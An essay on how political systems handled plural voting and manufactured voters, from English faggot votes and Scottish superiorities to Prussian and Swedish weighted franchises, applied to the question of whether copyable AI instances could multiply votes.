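# How Political Systems Have Handled Multiplied Votes, and What This Means for Copyable AI

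## What multiplying votes means, and why copying matters

Multiplying votes means turning one will into several votes. A landowner, company or government that wants to win an election can try to persuade existing voters, or it can create more votes for its own side. Lawmakers have fought the second tactic for centuries. This tactic matters again because software is easy to copy, and some software can now argue, plan and act well enough that people have started to ask about its place in politics.

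The *franchise* is the legal right to vote, along with the rules for who has it. In most democracies those rules give adult citizens one vote each. *General Comment 25* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee's official interpretation of the main international treaty on civil and political rights, says that "one person, one vote must apply" and that one elector's vote should equal another's. A state can meet the first requirement but not the second, as Georgia did. Every qualified voter there had a single vote in statewide primaries, but the state counted the result by county units. Echols County had one unit for every 938 residents and Fulton County one for every 92,721, so a resident of Echols had as much weight in the count as 99 residents of Fulton. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the system down in *Gray v. Sanders* (1963).

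The rule "one person, one vote" doesn't specify who counts as a person. William Blackstone (1765), in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, divided persons into natural ones, meaning human beings, and artificial ones, which human laws create "for the purposes of society and government". Corporations are the standard example of artificial persons, and a few municipalities let companies vote in local elections. The important difference for voting is how quickly each kind can be created. A human takes most of two decades to reach voting age, but someone can create a company by filing a form and paying a fee. Equal voting has always relied on new human voters being added slowly, an assumption that rarely had to be stated.

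AI systems have no vote in public elections today. If they ever got one, the supply problem would be far worse than it is with companies. An AI model is a stored file of numbers produced by training, and an *AI instance* is one running copy of it. Many instances can run from the same file at once if there is enough hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) count fast, exact reproduction among the most basic features of software. They expect it to produce population changes within a fraction of one lifetime that would take humans centuries.

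It is unclear what an electoral registrar would count as one AI voter. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper about how users recognise a chatbot's character, separates the abstract model from the running execution, the conversation, and the wider software that supports them. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) weighs views on which each instance has its own mind against views on which the mind belongs to the model, or to a stable personality that the model can produce repeatedly. So a firm running a million conversations is running one mind on some accounts and a million on others. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person. The choice of unit would decide elections because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), "one AI instance, one vote" favours whoever copies fastest.

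(An AI that casts a ballot doesn't multiply anything by itself. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) imagines assigning each citizen one AI agent that would vote on legislation according to its owner's preferences. There would still be as many votes as citizens.)

### Three ways to gain weight

The simplest way to gain political weight is for the law to grant it. *Plural voting* lets one person lawfully cast more than one vote in the same election. A *weighted franchise* makes some voters' ballots count for more, usually based on wealth or tax paid. Blackstone's England had plural voting, and he rather approved of it. The richest man had only one vote in any one place, but he could probably vote in several places if he had property in each. Privileges like these are visible in the statutes, and a legislature can repeal them.

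Even where the law grants no one extra votes, a person can gain them by creating extra voters. A *controller* is the person or organisation that decides how a set of created voters will vote, and a *fictitious voter* is someone given the legal qualification to vote only so that a controller gains a vote. Blackstone defended the property qualification by raising a closely related worry. He wrote that people in a very "mean" (poor) situation had "no will of their own", and that their votes would only give a wealthy or artful man a larger share in the election. He also conceded that if everyone could be trusted to vote freely, everyone should have a vote, however poor.

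Modern democracies have rejected his remedy (the UN Human Rights Committee calls property requirements unreasonable), but I think the diagnosis survives it.

The number of independent decision-makers behind the ballots is what matters, and a controller adds ballots without adding decision-makers.

Computer networks have the same problem. In a *Sybil attack*, one participant gains influence by posing as many. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large open network cannot realistically prevent this unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different participant. Without one, only the attacker's resources limit how many participants it can pose as. Someone with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pose as at least fifty participants.

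Influence can also grow without any new votes. Citizens take part in public affairs through debate and organisation as well as at the ballot box, and the UN Human Rights Committee protects both. Someone who can fake a crowd can therefore gain influence without casting extra votes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of coordinated AI agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus cheaply. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at African politics, argues that effective operations still depend on local human networks, so campaigns that mix people and machines are likelier than fully automated ones. Both papers describe the threat more than they measure it. Defences that work at the polling station won't stop fake crowds, because their members don't have to register to vote.

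### Five features for comparing cases

Land deeds, shell companies and AI instances look very different, but the same five features largely determine how dangerous each one is.

*Cost per extra vote* covers everything the controller must spend to get one more vote accepted, including fees, bribes and paperwork.

*Delay* is the time before the new vote counts. In Blackstone's day, a county voter generally had to hold his land for twelve months before he could vote, which made it hard to create voters once a contest was under way.

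*Visibility* is how easily officials can spot the scheme. Blackstone partly blamed Rome's collapse into disorder on a lack of visibility, because nobody could tell "the spurious from the real voter" after the city extended citizenship across Italy.

*Obedience* is how reliably the created voter does what the controller wants.

*Weight* is how much each created vote counts. Two created votes in Echols County would have helped a schemer far more than two in Fulton.

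A scheme can score high on one feature and low on another, and visibility helps stop it only if the people watching want to stop it. Under Queen Anne, the Crown created twelve peers together, each with a seat and a vote in the House of Lords. New peers cost the Crown little, could vote soon, and had votes equal to any other lord's. But the move was public, and under the next king the Lords passed a bill to limit the size of the peerage, which the Commons rejected. According to Blackstone, leading members of the Commons wanted to keep their own route into the Lords open.

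### When creating votes pays

Creating *n* votes pays when

*n* × *c* < *V* × Δ*p*

where *c* is the cost of each vote, *V* is what winning is worth to the controller, and Δ*p* is the rise in the chance of winning that the *n* votes bring. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, build on the same trade-off. They set the value of winning at 1 and ask for voting rules under which extra votes always cost more than they gain.

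In an invented town, 400 voters are electing a mayor. A developer will make £100,000 if candidate A wins, but the forecast has A losing 190 to 210. If the forecast were certain, 21 extra votes would elect A, and the developer would profit from buying them at any price below about £4,760 each.

Forecasts are uncertain, so suppose each resident independently has a 47.5 per cent chance of backing A. The margin then has a standard deviation of about 20 votes, and A has roughly a 16 per cent chance of winning without help. Each extra vote from an obedient recruit or copy moves the expected margin by one. The table compares human recruits at £2,000 each with copies at £1 each.

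| Extra votes | A's chance of winning | Value of the rise | Cost of recruits | Cost of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | £15,000 | £20,000 | £10 |
| 20 | 50% | £34,100 | £40,000 | £20 |
| 30 | 69% | £53,300 | £60,000 | £30 |
| 40 | 84% | £68,300 | £80,000 | £40 |
| 60 | 98% | £81,900 | £120,000 | £60 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | £84,100 | £200,000 | £100 |

Recruits cost the developer more than they bring in, whatever their number. The best return comes at around 30 votes, where each vote adds about £1,780 of expected value, so any price above that would keep the scheme from starting. Copies bring in more than they cost in every row. The developer would keep adding them until the next copy brought in less than £1, at about 98 copies, having spent under £100 to turn a likely loss into a near-certain win.

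The other side can buy copies too. In an even race, one more vote is worth about £2,000 to either backer and each copy costs £1, so neither has much reason to stop buying until the spending approaches the value of the prize. By then, the copies could outnumber the residents by hundreds to one.

The other features affect the calculation through the price. A fine adds to *c* in proportion to the chance of getting caught. A year's waiting period adds a year's living costs to the price of a human recruit, but almost nothing to the price of a stored file. Disobedience raises the price of each useful vote. Suppose recruits cost the developer £1,200 each. If they all obey, forty of them cost £48,000 and add £68,300 of expected value. But if one in five votes for the rival, each recruit adds only 0.6 of a vote on average, the price per useful vote rises back to £2,000, and the scheme loses money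 again.

It's also easy to use the wrong value for *c*, which should be the price of a vote that officials accept. If the town registers only people who appear in person with proof of identity, a million free copies of a model add no votes unless the developer can also get identities for them.

### Where the comparison with the past weakens

Past fictitious voters were usually human beings who could decide for themselves. A tenant or a hired recruit could take the money and vote the other way, and the secret ballot made that safe. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that voters cannot waive secrecy, which stops a buyer from demanding proof of how they voted. Copies of an AI model offer much less of this protection. A controller can test the model beforehand, give every instance the same instructions, and expect broadly similar behaviour from all of them. The copies won't be perfectly reliable,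 but they would tend to fail together, whereas humans defect one at a time. A defence that worked because recruits were free to cheat whoever paid them may therefore do very little against copies.

The other difference is that a defence could wrong the voters it removes if they are AIs. When a legislature strikes a shell company off the roll, it wrongs nobody in particular, since the humans behind the company keep their own votes. But some future AI systems might be *digital minds*, with experiences or interests of their own. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical one called Emma, whose mind works much like an ordinary adult's. She has no say in the laws she lives under, and her maker prevents her from even forming political views, for fear of annoying customers. The paper concludes that this plausibly wrongs her.

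Nobody knows whether any AI system is, or will be, like Emma. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect society to build vast numbers of AIs without agreeing on whether they are sentient. If some of them are sentient, the town in the example has a harder problem than fraud, because shutting out all 98 copies would protect the residents' votes but might also silence someone with a fair claim to be heard.

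## Extra votes for wealth and education, and how they ended

In the nineteenth century, several European states openly gave extra votes to wealthier or better-educated men. Britain tied these votes to places, Belgium to personal qualifications, Prussia to a man's rank among local taxpayers, and Sweden to how much tax he paid.

### Britain: a vote in every constituency

A British voter qualified separately in each constituency. A man who lived in one, kept an office in a second and owned land in a third could vote in all three. If he had a degree, he could often vote again, because several universities elected their own members of Parliament.

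In 1892 George Shaw-Lefevre, a Liberal MP who wanted to end plural voting, told the House of Commons that he had five votes: two for premises he occupied, two for land he owned and one for his university. He said he had never sought them. He also described an Oxford tutor who voted eighteen times at the general election of 1874, and passed on a report about a clergyman who collected qualifications as a hobby, held fifty of them, and voted in forty places at a single election. These stories come from a speech against the practice, so they are probably close to the extreme. Constituencies then polled on different days over several weeks, and a man with many qualifications could use them only if he had the time and the train fares to travel between them.

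Even so, the extra votes mattered nationally. In December 1910 the Liberals and the Unionists (the Conservatives and their allies) finished almost level in the Commons. Both parties' headquarters agreed that plural voting had won the Unionists 29 seats. If the Liberals had won those seats instead, they would have led by nearly 60.

### Belgium: up to three votes for each man

Until 1893, only wealthier taxpayers could vote in Belgium. A general strike that year forced parliament to give every male citizen over 25 a vote, but it limited the effect of the change by giving some men one or two extra votes. A man could earn extra votes with a diploma, with savings of at least 2,000 francs (or an annuity of 100 francs), or by heading a family and paying at least five francs in a particular tax.

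A man could have at most three votes in a parliamentary election, however many of these qualifications he met. A labourer with no family, savings or diploma had one vote, while a householder with a little money in the bank might have three, the same as a millionaire. In local elections, heads of families who paid more tax or owned more valuable land could have a fourth vote.

This system was mild compared with the two that follow, since the most favored voters had only three times as many votes as the least favored. Belgian workers still hated it, and held two more general strikes, in 1902 and 1913, to demand its abolition.

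### Prussia: three classes of taxpayer

Prussia, the largest German state, gave most adult men a vote for the lower house of its parliament from 1849, but sorted them into three very unequal classes. Officials ranked the voters in each district by the direct taxes they paid. The highest taxpayers, who together paid a third of the total, formed the first class. Those who paid the next third formed the second, and everyone else formed the third. Each class chose a third of the district's electors, or as close to a third as the number allowed, and the electors of the whole constituency then met to choose its members of parliament.

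Take an invented ward with 161 voters, who pay 9,000 marks between them and choose three electors.

| Class | Voters | Tax paid by each | Tax from the class | Electors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 factory owner | 3,000 marks | 3,000 marks | 1 |
| Second | 10 merchants and professionals | 300 marks | 3,000 marks | 1 |
| Third | 150 workers and shopkeepers | 20 marks | 3,000 marks | 1 |

The factory owner's vote counts as much as the votes of all 150 men in the third class combined. If he and six of the ten merchants agree, those seven men choose two of the three electors, and the other 154 cannot prevent it.

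A man who was alone in the first class gained no more electors by getting richer. If his tax bill rose tenfold, he would still be alone in that class, officials would split the remaining tax equally between the other two classes, and he would still choose one elector. Some wards split their electors less evenly. In a ward with five, the first and third classes chose two each and the second chose one, so a man alone in the first class chose 40 per cent of the electors.

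A voter's class also depended on how much tax his neighbours paid. In Berlin in 1893, a man could vote in the first class by paying twelve marks of tax in the poorest district, but he had to pay 27,000 marks in the street of the Reich Chancellery. Bernhard von Bülow, the German chancellor, lived in that street and so had to vote in the third class in 1903.

*The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise* (Becker and Hornung, 2020) puts the average weight of a first-class voter at about 17.5 times that of a third-class voter, with wider gaps in individual wards. Its best-known example is Alfred Krupp, the steel and artillery manufacturer from Essen, who was the only first-class voter in his ward. His firm employed more than 20,000 people when he died in 1887, according to German History in Documents and Images, a collection of historical sources. Krupp was an extreme case but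 not a unique one, since in 1908 the first class consisted of a single person in 2,214 of Prussia's 29,028 wards.

Krupp's home town, Essen, also shows how much the counting rule mattered. Men's votes counted equally in elections to the Reichstag, the parliament of the whole German Empire. Krupp's son stood for the Reichstag in Essen in 1887, and Krupp appealed to his employees to support him. The son lost to the Catholic Centre Party's candidate by 17,411 votes to 18,993 (Wolbring 2000, *Krupp und die Öffentlichkeit im 19. Jahrhundert*).

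Prussian voters also had to declare their choice in public. The third class voted first and then left the room, while men in the first class could stay and watch everyone else vote. Many first-class voters employed the men they were watching. An employer who was alone in the first class could therefore choose that class's electors himself and pressure the men choosing the third class's electors.

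In Prussia's 1913 election, the Social Democrats won about 28 per cent of the primary vote but only 10 of the 443 seats, while the German Conservative Party won 149 seats with about 15 per cent. The voting classes were only one cause of this gap. Prussia had also barely redrawn its constituencies as the cities grew, and turnout was very low in Conservative strongholds.

### Sweden: votes in proportion to tax

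Sweden had the most extreme rule of the four, though only in local government. Under the Municipality Act of 1862, the more tax a person paid, the more votes he had, with no upper limit in the countryside, where about four in five Swedes lived. By the end of the century the rural rate was one vote for each tenth of a krona paid in a particular tax. A smallholder who paid half a krona had five votes. Companies voted on the same terms, so an ironworks that paid 1,000 kronor would have had 10,000.

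In Kila, in western Sweden, people at a meeting once voted on a dog tax by walking to opposite sides of the room. Twelve supported it and eleven opposed it. On appeal, the county governor agreed that the meeting should have counted votes by tax paid, but he let the result stand because one supporter had more votes than all eleven opponents together. Uppenberg and Olsson (2021, *Under the Landlord's Thumb*) found this case among the appeals that Swedes sent to the government.

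A government inquiry in 1871 found that one person or company held a majority of the votes in 54 of Sweden's 2,354 municipalities, and at least a quarter in another 300. In 61 per cent of municipalities, a single voter held at least a tenth.

Defenders of the system pointed out that large voters often didn't use their power. Sundbärg (1904), in *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, an official-sounding handbook for foreign readers, put this down to the "innate moderation" of the Swedish people. The appeals suggest a less flattering explanation. As Uppenberg and Olsson read them, large voters let their neighbours count heads on small matters and brought out their full weight when something important came up. When a municipality near Stockholm voted in 1882 on buying shares in a railway, the local ironworks fought all the way to the King in Council for the votes on land it had leased out.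 (It lost.)

The first limit, introduced in 1900, allowed a rural voter at most 5,000 votes and at most a tenth of the municipality's total. In towns, the limits were 100 votes and a fiftieth of the total. Uppenberg and Olsson call this very mild and report that it affected only 42 municipalities. That is surprisingly few for a one-tenth limit, given the 1871 findings, so the official count may have covered only the worst cases.

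Guinchard's *Sweden* (1914) describes the gentler scale that had replaced it by then. A rural voter had one vote for each 100 kronor of taxable income up to 1,000 kronor, then one for each further 500, up to a maximum of 40. A labourer with 600 kronor had six votes, and a landowner reached 40 at a little over 15,500 kronor. The old one-tenth limit still applied in the countryside. The richest voter had once had thousands of times as many votes as the labourer, but now had less than seven times as many.

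### Mill's case for educated voters

People defended unequal votes with two main arguments. The first was that those who paid more should decide more. *The Evolution of Popular Politics in Nineteenth Century Sweden* (Bengtsson, 2021) describes how Swedes of the time thought of a municipality as something like a joint-stock company, in which paying more tax bought a larger share of the power. The second was that some people make better political decisions than others. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861).

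Mill wanted nearly everyone to have a vote, because he thought that people without one are easy to ignore and that taking part in politics educates them. But he didn't think everyone should have an *equal* vote. He argued that when two people disagree about something that concerns them both, the wiser one's opinion deserves more weight, and that the same is true of a nation's affairs. He thought anyone could reasonably feel insulted at having no say, but only a fool would feel insulted because someone better informed had a larger say.

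John Stuart Mill refused to count wealth as evidence of wisdom, because luck has so much to do with who gets rich. He preferred to award extra votes by examination, or by occupation until examinations existed. In his 1859 pamphlet *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform*, he sketched a scale that ran from one vote for an unskilled labourer and two for a skilled one up to five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. He wanted any man, however poor, to be able to earn extra votes by showing that he had the knowledge. He also insisted that the educated as a group should never have enough votes to outvote everyone else, because they would then make laws for their own benefit.

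Good judgment is hard to measure, so every state needs a proxy for it, and the most convenient one is usually in the tax records. Uppenberg and Olsson trace how Swedish politicians took up the ideal of a citizen capable of independent judgment, then measured that capacity by what he owned. Bengtsson found the same reasoning among later defenders, who took a good income as a sign of responsibility, insight and the leisure to think about politics. Belgium gave extra votes for diplomas, but also for savings. Mill's idea still has supporters who hope to measure judgment better. In 2018 the philosopher Thomas Mulligan proposed that an algorithm should estimate each voter's ability and give abler voters more votes.

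Better measurement would still leave the problem of self-interest, because clever people also vote for what suits them. The evidence from Prussia and Sweden fits this fairly well. Becker and Hornung worked out where Prussian MPs stood from all 329 recorded votes in the lower house between 1867 and 1903. MPs from constituencies with more unequal votes turned out to be *more* liberal, which in that period meant favouring low taxes and free markets, and the link was strongest in regions with large firms. This goes against the usual view that the three-class system simply served conservative landowners. In industrial areas the heaviest voters were factory owners, and their MPs voted much as factory owners would have wished. (The study compares constituencies under one system, so it can't show what equal votes would have produced. The Social Democrats, whom an equal vote would have helped most,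 didn't win a single seat until 1908.)

*The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education* (Lindgren and Pettersson-Lidbom, 2021) estimates that Swedish municipalities spent 90 to 120 per cent more on schools where non-farming interests held all the votes than where landowners held a majority. Mill would have approved of the higher spending. But it depended on which kind of wealth dominated a municipality, and nobody had tested the voters' judgment.

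Mill's belief that voting educates people also counts against his scheme. Sundbärg's handbook, which was generally favourable to the Swedish system, conceded that it kept from ordinary people the "valuable education" of taking a fuller part in local life. Mill could answer that everyone would still have one vote under his plan, but people may not bother to use a vote that counts for little. In Prussia's 1913 election, about 30 per cent of the third class turned out, against 51 per cent of the first. In the Reichstag election the year before, when votes were equal, 84.5 per cent of Prussian voters took part. Public voting and slow weekday polling also kept people away from the Prussian election, so the low weight of third-class votes can't fully explain the low turnout.

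Mill's safeguards also depend on a legislature that sets the voting weights fairly and later reduces them if the educated grow too strong. But the legislators who would have to vote for that reduction would themselves have been elected by the extra votes.

### How the extra votes ended

In practice that last problem kept these systems alive for a very long time. The Chartists, a mass movement for working men's political rights, were attacking plural voting in Britain by 1842, and Parliament abolished it for its own elections in 1948. The Liberals had tried in 1906, when they controlled the Commons, but the House of Lords rejected their bill. They tried again in 1913, after a new law had cut the Lords' veto to a delay. The Lords rejected the bill again, and the First World War broke out before the delay had run its course. The reform of 1918 was a compromise that limited each person to two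 votes at a general election, one for a home and one for either business premises or a university. A Labour government removed the second vote thirty years later. (Local plural voting lasted until 1969 in the rest of Great Britain, and companies still have a role in City of London elections.)

Becker and Hornung note that in Prussia, MPs from districts dominated by large landowners blocked repeated attempts to introduce equal votes. A moderate reform then failed in 1910 because the left would accept only the equal vote used in Reichstag elections, while the centre and right, who by then disliked the three-class system, wanted to replace it with extra votes on the Belgian model.

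Sweden's system was especially hard to change. Local voters chose the county councils, which chose the First Chamber, the upper house of the national parliament (the Riksdag). The richest local voters therefore had great influence over a chamber that could block any change to local voting. Members proposed a limit at every session after 1862, but the upper house kept replying that the law already did enough. Even a mild cap took until 1900. By then industrial companies had begun to dominate whole municipalities, and large landowners, who had been happy with unlimited votes while they held most of them, now saw a reason for a limit.

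The end of the First World War broke the deadlock in three of the four countries. Germany's revolutionary government proclaimed equal suffrage on 12 November 1918, the day after the armistice, ending the three-class system. The Riksdag agreed to equal votes five weeks later, and Swedes had one vote each in the local elections of spring 1919. Belgium held its first national election with one vote per man the same year. The Riksdag's *The fight for the right to vote* attributes the Swedish reform to wartime sacrifices, food shortages and above all the collapse of the German Empire, which made Swedish conservatives fear violence if they blocked reform. The king and leading businessmen had already come to accept it.

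Plural voting could end without a war, as it did in New Zealand's general elections in 1889. But argument alone rarely persuaded the people who held extra votes to give them up. No court ended any of the four European systems, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court ended Georgia's county unit system.

Once politicians had agreed to end the extra votes, doing so was easy. The state itself had granted them, so officials only had to stop granting them. They already had a list of voters' names, and nobody had to find out whether two names belonged to the same person or whether a voter really existed. Britain's case was slightly harder, because one person could qualify in several constituencies. The Irish Free State, which had inherited British rules, dealt with this in 1923 by letting each elector register in only one place.

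If a legislature gave votes to AI instances by statute, it could also remove them by statute. Passing that repeal would be hard, probably harder than it was in Sweden, because a firm that gained votes by running more copies could build a majority before its opponents had a bill ready. Swedish landowners could not double their tax payments that quickly.

Repeal also works only against votes that the law openly multiplies. Sweden's 1862 act was a halfway measure that gave tenant farmers the votes attached to the land they leased, to reduce the number held by large landowners. The peasant farmers' representatives also wanted an upper limit on votes, because they expected landlords to control their tenants whatever the law said. Uppenberg and Olsson examined tenancy contracts from 20 municipalities in southern Sweden and found that in all but three the landlord had reserved some or all of the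 tenants' votes for himself. The King in Council repeatedly ruled such clauses illegal, but only when someone complained, and county governors sometimes sided with the landlord.

When Lars Trulsson, a farmhand, took on a tenancy in 1860, he signed away every vote attached to his farm. The law forbade this in 1862, but he signed the same clause again in 1878, and his landlord didn't change it until 1888.

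## Splitting land to create voters

Lars Trulsson's landlord took over votes that the law had attached to a farm. British and Irish landowners often created new voters as well. From 1430, a man could vote for an English county's members of Parliament if he owned a *freehold* there worth forty shillings (£2) a year. A freehold was land he owned outright or held for life. *A balancing Act?* notes that he didn't have to live in the county. Because the vote came with the land, a landowner with a good lawyer could create many voters by drawing up many title deeds.

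Suppose a squire owned a farm worth £20 a year and wanted ten votes.

1. He divided the farm on paper into ten strips, each worth £2 a year.
2. He conveyed each strip to a dependant, such as a servant, a nephew or a shopkeeper who relied on his custom.
3. Each dependant went to the poll and openly voted for the squire's candidate.
4. After the election, each conveyed his strip back, as he had privately promised to do.

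The squire could keep farming the land, and the scheme cost him little more than the lawyer's fees. People called these recruits *faggot voters*. ECPPEC, a research project on eighteenth-century English elections, defines a faggot voter as a man who met the property qualification but held only the title to a subdivided piece of a larger property.

The *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695* (passed in 1696, despite its name) voided any conveyance of land or houses made "in order to multiply Voices" and allowed only one vote per house. It also stopped trustees from using land to qualify to vote unless they actually possessed it or received its rents.

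The ban had weaknesses. An opponent had to show why the squire had conveyed the land, and the squire could claim that he had given it to his nephew out of affection. The Act set no fine for splitting. If the conveyance was void, the squire still owned the land, as he had intended. Blackstone describes a cleverer rule, which Parliament added under Queen Anne, that cancelled the secret promise to return the land and let the dependant keep it. Every recruit then had a reason to break his promise, though a servant who kept the land could expect to lose his job.

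The 1696 Act also let candidates demand an oath, which British History Online's *William III, 1695-6* prints in full. The voter swore that he was a freeholder, that his land was worth forty shillings a year and lay in a place he named, and that he hadn't already voted. A man who owned no land would have to commit perjury to take it. But the squire's nephew could take it fairly comfortably, since he did hold a deed and didn't have to say how he got it.

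### Pontefract

In some English boroughs, the right to vote was attached to particular plots of land, called *burgages*. The number of votes should have stayed fixed, but owners could split the plots or transfer them to friends. In Pontefract, in Yorkshire, the number of voters rose from about 130 in 1700 to over 250 in 1715, nearly twenty years after splitting was banned. By 1774 it had fallen back to 130.

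ECPPEC doesn't explain the fall, but the most likely reason is that a few rich men had bought up the plots and, since they already controlled the elections, didn't need to create more votes. One MP sold 86 plots in 1741 for £9,600, or about £112 each. By 1754 two owners together held 177, and had agreed that each would offer the other first refusal before selling.

In 1768 the two main owners, Lord Galway and John Walsh, planned to use faggot voters and didn't bother to canvass the town or provide the usual food and drink. Supporters of a rival, Sir Rowland Winn, occupied the town hall and stopped the owners' men from voting until Winn had a majority. The House of Commons declared the election void, and a court convicted the leaders of the riot.

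The townspeople won by legal means in 1783, when the Commons ruled that the right to vote belonged to householders who lived in the borough. By 1826 Pontefract had about 820 voters. A lawyer could draw up a deed in an afternoon, but a resident householder needed a house and had to live in it. (Patrons could still work on the houses. In Minehead, people accused the Luttrell family of letting buildings decay so that they would no longer carry votes.)

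### Scotland: votes without land

Scottish law made splitting even easier, because a voter didn't need land he could use. Under feudal law, two people could have rights over the same field. One held the *property* and could farm it or collect the rent. The other, as his feudal lord, held the *superiority*, which might bring in a few pence a year. The county vote went with the superiority, if it was held directly from the Crown. In a Commons debate of 1820, recorded in Hansard, James Abercromby complained that a Scottish landowner with £10,000 a year might have no vote.

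Adam, in *View of the Political State of Scotland in the Last Century*, sets out the usual way of making a vote. Stripped of most of its legal vocabulary, it went like this:

1. The landowner granted the property to a trusted friend, who was not the intended voter. That left the landowner with only the superiority.
2. He surrendered the estate to the Crown and received it back under a new charter, which included an authority to put someone in formal possession.
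3. He passed that authority to the intended voter and gave him the superiority for life. The voter registered his title and could join the roll a year later.
4. The friend gave the property back.

The landowner now had his farms and rents back. The voter had a vote and an almost worthless title, the superiority, which would return to the landowner's family when the voter died.

The usual qualification was land rated at £400 Scots, or about £33 sterling, in a seventeenth-century valuation, so an estate rated at £4,000 Scots could support ten voters. The Spectator, describing the system in its last years, reported that two rival families in 1818 had bought small pieces of superiority, some rated at £10 Scots, and combined them into votes. A voter made this way had no right to enter any of the land that qualified him.

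A feudal lord who wanted to create voters by dividing his rights over land sometimes needed the consent of the person who held that land under him. The Duke of Montrose was feudal lord over some of Sir James Colquhoun's lands. He passed part of his estate to his son, who divided the superiority (the feudal lord's rights) into fourteen parts to make fourteen voters. Colquhoun objected that nobody could give him extra feudal lords without his agreement. He won in 1781, and the House of Lords upheld the decision the next year.

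Adam's book prints a confidential report from 1788 that Whig politicians used to keep track of all 2,662 county voters in Scotland. Of the 178 voters in Aberdeenshire, 44 held life titles on the Duke of Gordon's estate, including two of the duke's brothers, a judge, and an Aberdeen watchmaker. The report lists another 33 under the Earl of Fife, including the earl himself. In all, it lists exactly half of Aberdeenshire's voters under a patron.

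Other counties were worse. The Spectator counts 35 voters in Renfrewshire with land of their own and 105 with only a superiority. In Dunbartonshire, nearly all of the 69 votes were paper votes, and four people controlled 36 of them.

Landowners sold votes as well as lending them. Brash (1974), in *Papers on Scottish Electoral Politics 1832-1854*, records two sales in Midlothian in 1816, at £1,560 and £1,660, and the going rate in Dunbartonshire in 1821 was about £1,400. The cheaper Midlothian vote went to a naval lieutenant who, according to a letter of the time, was "wanting Promotion". Buyers like him tended to support whichever government could find them a job, and did not obey the landowner who had sold them the vote.

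The prices were high because there were few voters. An average county had about 80, so ten extra votes could easily decide an election. In Midlothian in 1812, Sir George Clerk beat his Whig opponent by 59 votes to 50. The next year, the Dundas family's party, which backed Clerk, prepared 23 of the 27 new claims to join the roll. Clerk won the next contest, in 1818, by 79 to 49. The one-year wait between registering a title and voting did not stop this, because the party had five years to prepare.

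When both sides created votes, those votes could cancel out. History of Parliament, a long-running study of MPs and elections, describes a contest that James Grant Suttie won by one vote. The 24 men voting on superiorities split evenly and the other voters divided 29 to 28, so the result would have been the same without the superiority votes.

Scotland also shows the danger of high property thresholds. By the time The Spectator wrote, land that met the £400 Scots qualification brought in nearly £800 sterling a year, hundreds of times the English requirement of forty shillings. The threshold did little to stop a duke from dividing a large estate to create voters. But it kept out small owners who might have outnumbered those voters, which made each created vote more powerful.

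### Why the oath failed

Parliament tried to stop these votes with an oath. Under the 1730s version, a voter could be made to swear that the estate was truly his own, that nobody had promised to give it back, and that his title was not "nominal or fictitious". If he refused, he lost his place on the roll, and if he lied, he could be tried for perjury.

The oath discouraged the older method, in which a friend held the land in trust and promised to return it. Lawyers responded by using superiorities granted for life, which actually belonged to the voter and ended at his death without any promise to return them. Some voters doubted at first whether they could honestly swear to such a title, but taking the oath soon became routine.

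Landowners also got around a law of 1743. Some votes depended on a medieval land valuation called the old extent, which landowners had been dividing to create more votes. Parliament refused to recognise any division made after September 1681. The rule was sound because no new division could meet that cutoff, but it did not cover the newer valuation, so landowners divided that instead.

Even so, patrons lost some votes because of the oath. The 1788 report often records whether a man would take it. The judge on the Duke of Gordon's list "Will not swear", and the watchmaker "Will scarcely swear". In Ayrshire the report marks at least eight of the Earl of Eglinton's voters as unwilling or doubtful. This was useful information, because any voter at an election meeting could demand that another take the oath. But the oath did not stop men who were willing to swear falsely.

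The oath also came too late. For most of the century, nobody could demand it until the meeting had elected a chairman, who had a casting vote. Men who would have refused to swear could therefore help choose the person who would break a tie. Parliament closed this gap in the 1790s.

Scotland's highest civil court had tried something better shortly before the general election of 1768. It ordered suspected voters to answer detailed questions. In one case, the voter's opponents wanted to know whether he had:

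- accepted the title only to create a vote
- paid anything for it, or made any profit from it
- ever received the title deeds
- left the landowner to cover the costs
- felt bound in conscience to give the title up whenever the landowner asked.

The court struck off voters who refused to answer. The House of Lords then reversed these decisions, which left the oath as the only accepted test, and the number of fictitious voters grew almost unchecked. In Moray, they so outnumbered the independent landowners that many landowners stopped attending elections and, in 1783, formed an association to abolish such votes. Some Moray voters stood trial for perjury after the 1784 election, but nobody was convicted.

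The Lords finally allowed voters to be questioned in 1790. Several Aberdeenshire voters refused to answer, or answered badly, and within months the court had removed them. The oath had failed to get such voters removed for over half a century. According to Adam, fictitious votes later returned in modified forms.

Questions about who had paid the fees and where the deeds were worked better than the oath because they dealt in facts. The oath required a man to judge whether his own title was "fictitious", and his patron's lawyer could supply a reassuring answer. The factual questions were much harder to evade. Officials could ask similar questions about an AI instance, such as who paid to start it, who profits from it and who can shut it down. The answers would usually identify who controls the instance, without anyone first having to settle whether it has a mind.

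### Reform, and more fictitious votes

The Scottish Reform Act of 1832 stopped people from gaining new votes through superiorities. It gave the county vote to owners of property worth £10 a year and to some larger tenants. About 33,000 people registered, more than ten times as many as before. Existing voters kept their votes for life.

Party agents soon found ways around the new rules. Property held for life could still qualify its holder to vote, so they divided small properties into £10 life interests. In 1836 The Spectator printed complaints that landlords were also adding two or three nominal tenants to the lease of a single farm. In 1838 it printed a Conservative report that 160 Whig "fagots" had been removed from the roll in the county of Edinburgh (Midlothian). If the report was right, the Whigs had created more voters there than the 128 people who voted in the whole county in 1818.

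A larger electorate made vote-making more expensive but did not end it. Many counties still had only one or two thousand voters, and according to Brash, the yearly dispute over the electoral roll often settled an election long before polling day. The Conservatives had the most land and money to put into this contest. In 1841 they won twenty of the thirty Scottish county seats, sixteen of them unopposed.

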